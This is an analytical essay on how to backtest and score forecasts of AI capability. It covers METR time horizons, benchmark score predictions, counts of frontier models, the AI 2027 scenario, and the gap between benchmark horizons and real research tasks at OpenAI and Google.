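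METR's January 2026 revision shows how much more accurate a forecasting method can look when it is tested on corrected data. Suppose a forecaster in August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, wanted to predict the 50% time horizon of the best model in late November, which turned out to be Claude Opus 4.5. METR published old (TH1) and new (TH1.1) values for six models up to GPT-5, enough to fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale with either version.

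| Method | Forecast | METR's measurement | Error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from GPT-5, TH1 | 138 minutes | 289 minutes | 1.07 |
| GPT-5's horizon, doubling every 207 days, TH1 | 199 minutes | 289 minutes | 0.54 |
| Line through six models, TH1 | 185 minutes | 289 minutes | 0.64 |
| Line through the same six models, TH1.1 | 287 minutes | 320 minutes | 0.16 |

A forecaster using this method in August 2025 would have been wrong by 0.64 doublings. The method looks four times as accurate with the revised values, but nobody had those values then. Comparing the revised forecast of 287 minutes with the 289 minutes METR first published would be even more misleading, because it would make the forecast look almost exactly right.

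The naive trend in the second row, which uses the doubling time Kwa and colleagues had already published, did slightly better than the fitted line. One case with six models can't show which method is better in general, but it shows why the comparison is needed.

### Scoring a range

Most forecasts come with a range. The simplest test of these ranges is their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Over many forecasts, 90% intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes. Coverage alone is a poor score, though, because a forecaster can raise it by giving wider ranges.

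A proper scoring rule removes that incentive. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. One such rule for a 90% interval is the interval score, where lower is better:

score = width of the interval + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

The 20 is 2 ÷ 0.1, where 0.1 is the intended chance that the outcome falls outside the interval. For time horizons, it makes sense to measure both the interval's width and the outcome's distance from it in doublings.

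Suppose each forecast in the table had a 90% interval of half a doubling either way, so the width is 1. The outcome fell 0.04 doublings outside the naive trend's interval, which gives a score of 1 + 20 × 0.04 = 1.8. It fell 0.14 doublings outside the interval for the line through the TH1 values, which scores 3.8. With one doubling either way, both intervals contain the outcome and both score 2, so the forecaster who fitted the line would have scored better with the wider interval. With the revised data, the narrow interval scores 1.0, with no penalty for a miss, so a forecaster who tested the method on that data would probably choose intervals that are too narrow.

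The outcomes used to test a forecast can be uncertain too. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The earlier trend forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 was 8 hours, with a 90% interval of 4 to 16 hours for the true horizon. Including measurement error widens the interval for METR's published figure to about 2 to 29 hours.

Collecting enough outcomes also takes a long time. Someone who makes a new one-year forecast every month has 12 forecasts after a year, but they cover largely the same period, and one unexpected jump in capability could make most of them wrong. Data since the start of 2023 contain only about three separate one-year periods.

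### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran one of the few systematic backtests in this field. They sorted 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks into four groups by release date. They fitted each forecasting method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

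The methods predicted benchmark scores from either training compute or release date. Some did this directly. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena or PC-1, the single score that best summarises a model's results across benchmarks. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
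|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The naive trend here is the direct route from release date. Forecasting from release date through PC-1 instead reduced the error by about a third. Compute gave slightly better results than release date, but only on the direct route. Forecasters therefore lose little by using release date when they lack compute figures, as they often do for the newest models.

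Some of the test's forecast periods were only two months long, so it provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. The benchmark scores come from a leaderboard that dates from 2024, so nobody could have used them before then. Elo ratings depend on which other models are in the pool, so a strict backtest would use the ratings as they stood on each past date.

Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts for January 2026, using Elo ratings because more of the leading models had them. For SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, they predicted 87% with the best available agent software and 54% with their own simple version. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as the last milestone on this benchmark before the forecast date. Anthropic reported about 81% for it, so the 87% forecast was roughly six points too high, which is less than the method's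 typical error of 9.5 points in the backtest.

It is more surprising that the forecast was too high. The paper had warned that its forecasts might be too low, because they ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. But the method also assumed that scores could rise to 100%. If the benchmark's faulty tests limit legitimate scores to about 84%, the forecast of 87% was never realistic.

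The 54% forecast is harder to score. It applies to software that limits an agent to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, so someone would have to run the newer models in the same set-up. The same problem affects the lower of the two forecasts (55% and 66%) for Cybench, a cybersecurity test. When making each forecast, a forecaster should name the source and set-up that will be used to score it.

Some of the paper's date ranges were too wide to be very useful. It predicted that AI would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Almost any date in the next several years would count as a success for coverage, but the interval score would penalise the width.

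### Forecasts from a capability index

Ho and colleagues found that a simple extrapolation of their capability index from the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the next year. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before the first reasoning models, and every model that later raised the frontier was a reasoning model. A stricter test would also refit the index using only the scores available in September 2024, because later results change the scores of older models.

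They also tested whether the index could predict METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship to a random 60% of the models and checked it on the other 40%, where the index explained 85% of the variation. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, explained 75%. This shows that the index and the time horizon are closely related. The test isn't a backtest, though, because a random split lets the forecaster use newer models to predict older ones, which is much easier than predicting models that don't exist yet.

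The forecast from late 2025, now about a year old, was that the frontier would rise by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). On Epoch's published scale, where 0.84 of these units equals 20 points, that is about 13 points a year (interval 11 to 16). The best score in Epoch's table rose by 11 points in the almost ten months after GPT-5, or about 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The public figure is well inside the interval and OpenAI's is just above it, so a straight line has fit well so far.

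Ho and colleagues extended the trend to 4.4 units in October 2028 and converted this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their conversion formula gives about 1,920 hours for 4.4 units. That is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 calendar weeks of 168 hours, so the 17-week forecast seems to use calendar weeks. The choice of week changes the predicted horizon by a factor of 4.2, or about two doublings, so anyone scoring the forecast first needs to establish which one it uses.

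A forecast of a different time horizon, how long a task AI can do without first writing out its reasoning, failed within months. The forecasters fitted data from 2019 to April 2026, and their median prediction was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the model could do nearly all the test tasks.

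### Forecasts of how many models will be released

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted how many models would exceed various levels of training compute, some of which appear in laws. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated how much would go to training, and divided that among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. These are some of their cumulative forecasts, with 90% intervals:

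| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

To check the method, they applied it to 2020–2023. All 24 actual counts fell inside the 90% intervals, which they considered strong evidence that the forecasts would hold. But they had set the model's parameters using data from the same years, so this wasn't a test on unseen data. If the intervals were accurate and the counts independent, all 24 would fall inside only about 8% of the time. The result may mean that the intervals are too wide or that the counts are closely correlated.

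The 2024 check is a little better because the forecasting model wasn't fitted to that year's counts. It estimated 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch had found 24. However, its inputs included the actual size of that year's largest training run.

Missing compute figures make the later forecasts hard to score. Epoch's 2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, which just reaches the bottom of the range forecast for the end of that year, but Epoch may have missed others, so the count is a minimum. A count above the top of the interval would show that a forecast was too low, but a low count can't show that it was too high. For example, Epoch has no record of a run above 10^27 FLOP, which is consistent with the forecast of 0 to 5 by the end of 2026 but would also be consistent with a forecast of 20 if most developers kept their figures secret.

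The database's rules have changed too. To qualify as notable on cost, a model must now cost at least 1% as much as the most expensive model, which wasn't required when Kumar and Manning made their forecast. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million at the price per FLOP Epoch estimates for Grok 4, so it would still qualify. Once the most expensive model costs more than $1 billion, some models above 10^25 FLOP might not qualify on cost, and the count could grow more slowly for that reason alone.

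### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, made its predictions as a detailed story, so its authors grade it differently. For each quantity they can measure, they estimate how many months of the scenario's progress the world has made and divide that by the number of months that have passed. If the world takes 12 months to make nine months of the scenario's progress, the pace is 75%.

In their first grading of the scenario's predictions for 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 they raised this to roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They calculated that a pace of 75% would bring an automated coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% in early 2028. By the same arithmetic, a pace of 70–90% would bring one between about February and September 2027.

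The rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the forecasters had changed what they graded. They dropped older predictions, including some about benchmarks in mid-2025, and left out the leading Chinese company's compute for lack of data. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. That revision made AI's contribution to research look further behind schedule.

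Some predictions can't be expressed as a percentage. In the scenario, China combines its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring compute in mid-2026, which the authors say doesn't seem to have happened. Their largest measured error was in predicting public attention to AI. They suspect they chose a poor survey question to measure it, but replacing a measure after seeing the result makes the test unfair.

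In August, AI's contribution to research was the part of the scenario furthest behind schedule. In November, thezvi described the same kind of speed-up as several months ahead of schedule. The assessment had changed because of a single new study of one company, Anthropic, by METR.

The study also found more acceleration than experts had forecast. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. It is too early to score Greenblatt's forecast against METR's estimate of about 2, because that estimate includes causes other than AI and the top of his range reaches the bottom of METR's. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

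### Benchmark tasks and real research

A forecast can be accurate for a benchmark and still mislead people about the work they care about. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that this has happened with time horizons. He uses data published by Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real research task that AI completes 80% of the time. His estimate is about 9 minutes at Google and, after he raised it to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

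He compares these figures with 80% horizons converted from Epoch's capability index. The converted horizons are about 6 hours for Google (41 times as long) and about 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times as long). The original AI 2027 scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. He also argues that the gap is growing.

Part of the gap may come from the conversion. The longest 80% horizon Naam cites from METR's own tests is about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. The newest models may well have longer horizons, but the ratio of 33 depends on the index still predicting horizons beyond the range METR has measured.

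OpenAI's main findings include success rates for two ranges of task length, which allow a rough check. The calculation below fits METR's curve to those rates, treating tasks in the two ranges as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric mean of each range's endpoints).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
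| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's figure of 16 minutes. The exact match is partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and the curve has to extend far below two hours. It still supports his claim that the 80% horizon on this work is minutes long.

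His claim about growth holds only at an 80% success rate. At 50%, the implied horizon on OpenAI's real tasks doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend. AI got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 50% result is firmer than the 80% one because there are only two success rates for each month, and the 50% estimate requires less extrapolation from them.

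Success rates also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. The average can therefore change when researchers give agents a different mix of work, even if the agents stay the same. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect such changes. They could also hide some improvement, because researchers might give better agents harder tasks.

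METR had already accepted part of Naam's argument. Naam notes that an expert who knows the work was thought to be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR timed. A tenfold difference would explain 3.3 of the five doublings between the two measures at OpenAI. The remaining gap is about threefold, or seven months of progress at one doubling every four months. According to Infobae, METR also warned in its study of Anthropic that the company's index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR's November tests used more open-ended tasks, which was a step towards measuring the difference.

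Another reply is that AI doesn't have to finish a task alone to speed up research. In a survey, OpenAI researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. In a separate poll, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. These are opinions, and people can overestimate how much AI helps them, but these answers are hard to explain if the agents are useful only for 16-minute tasks. Anthropic's researchers told METR that their progress came mainly from working with AI rather than from AI working alone.

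Which success rate matters depends on what happens when AI fails. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that METR's graph doesn't address reliability. That is a serious problem for someone who wants to leave an AI unsupervised, but less of one for a researcher who can run several agents, quickly check the results and discard the failures. Forecasters should choose the success rate and the kind of work before running a backtest, because the same seven months at OpenAI can support a doubling time of either 5 or 19 months.

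The company data alone can't yet support a backtest. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show a trend. OpenAI's series begins in January 2026, and the company changed its method between the September and November reports. A maintainer can save both versions now and start forecasting the next one.
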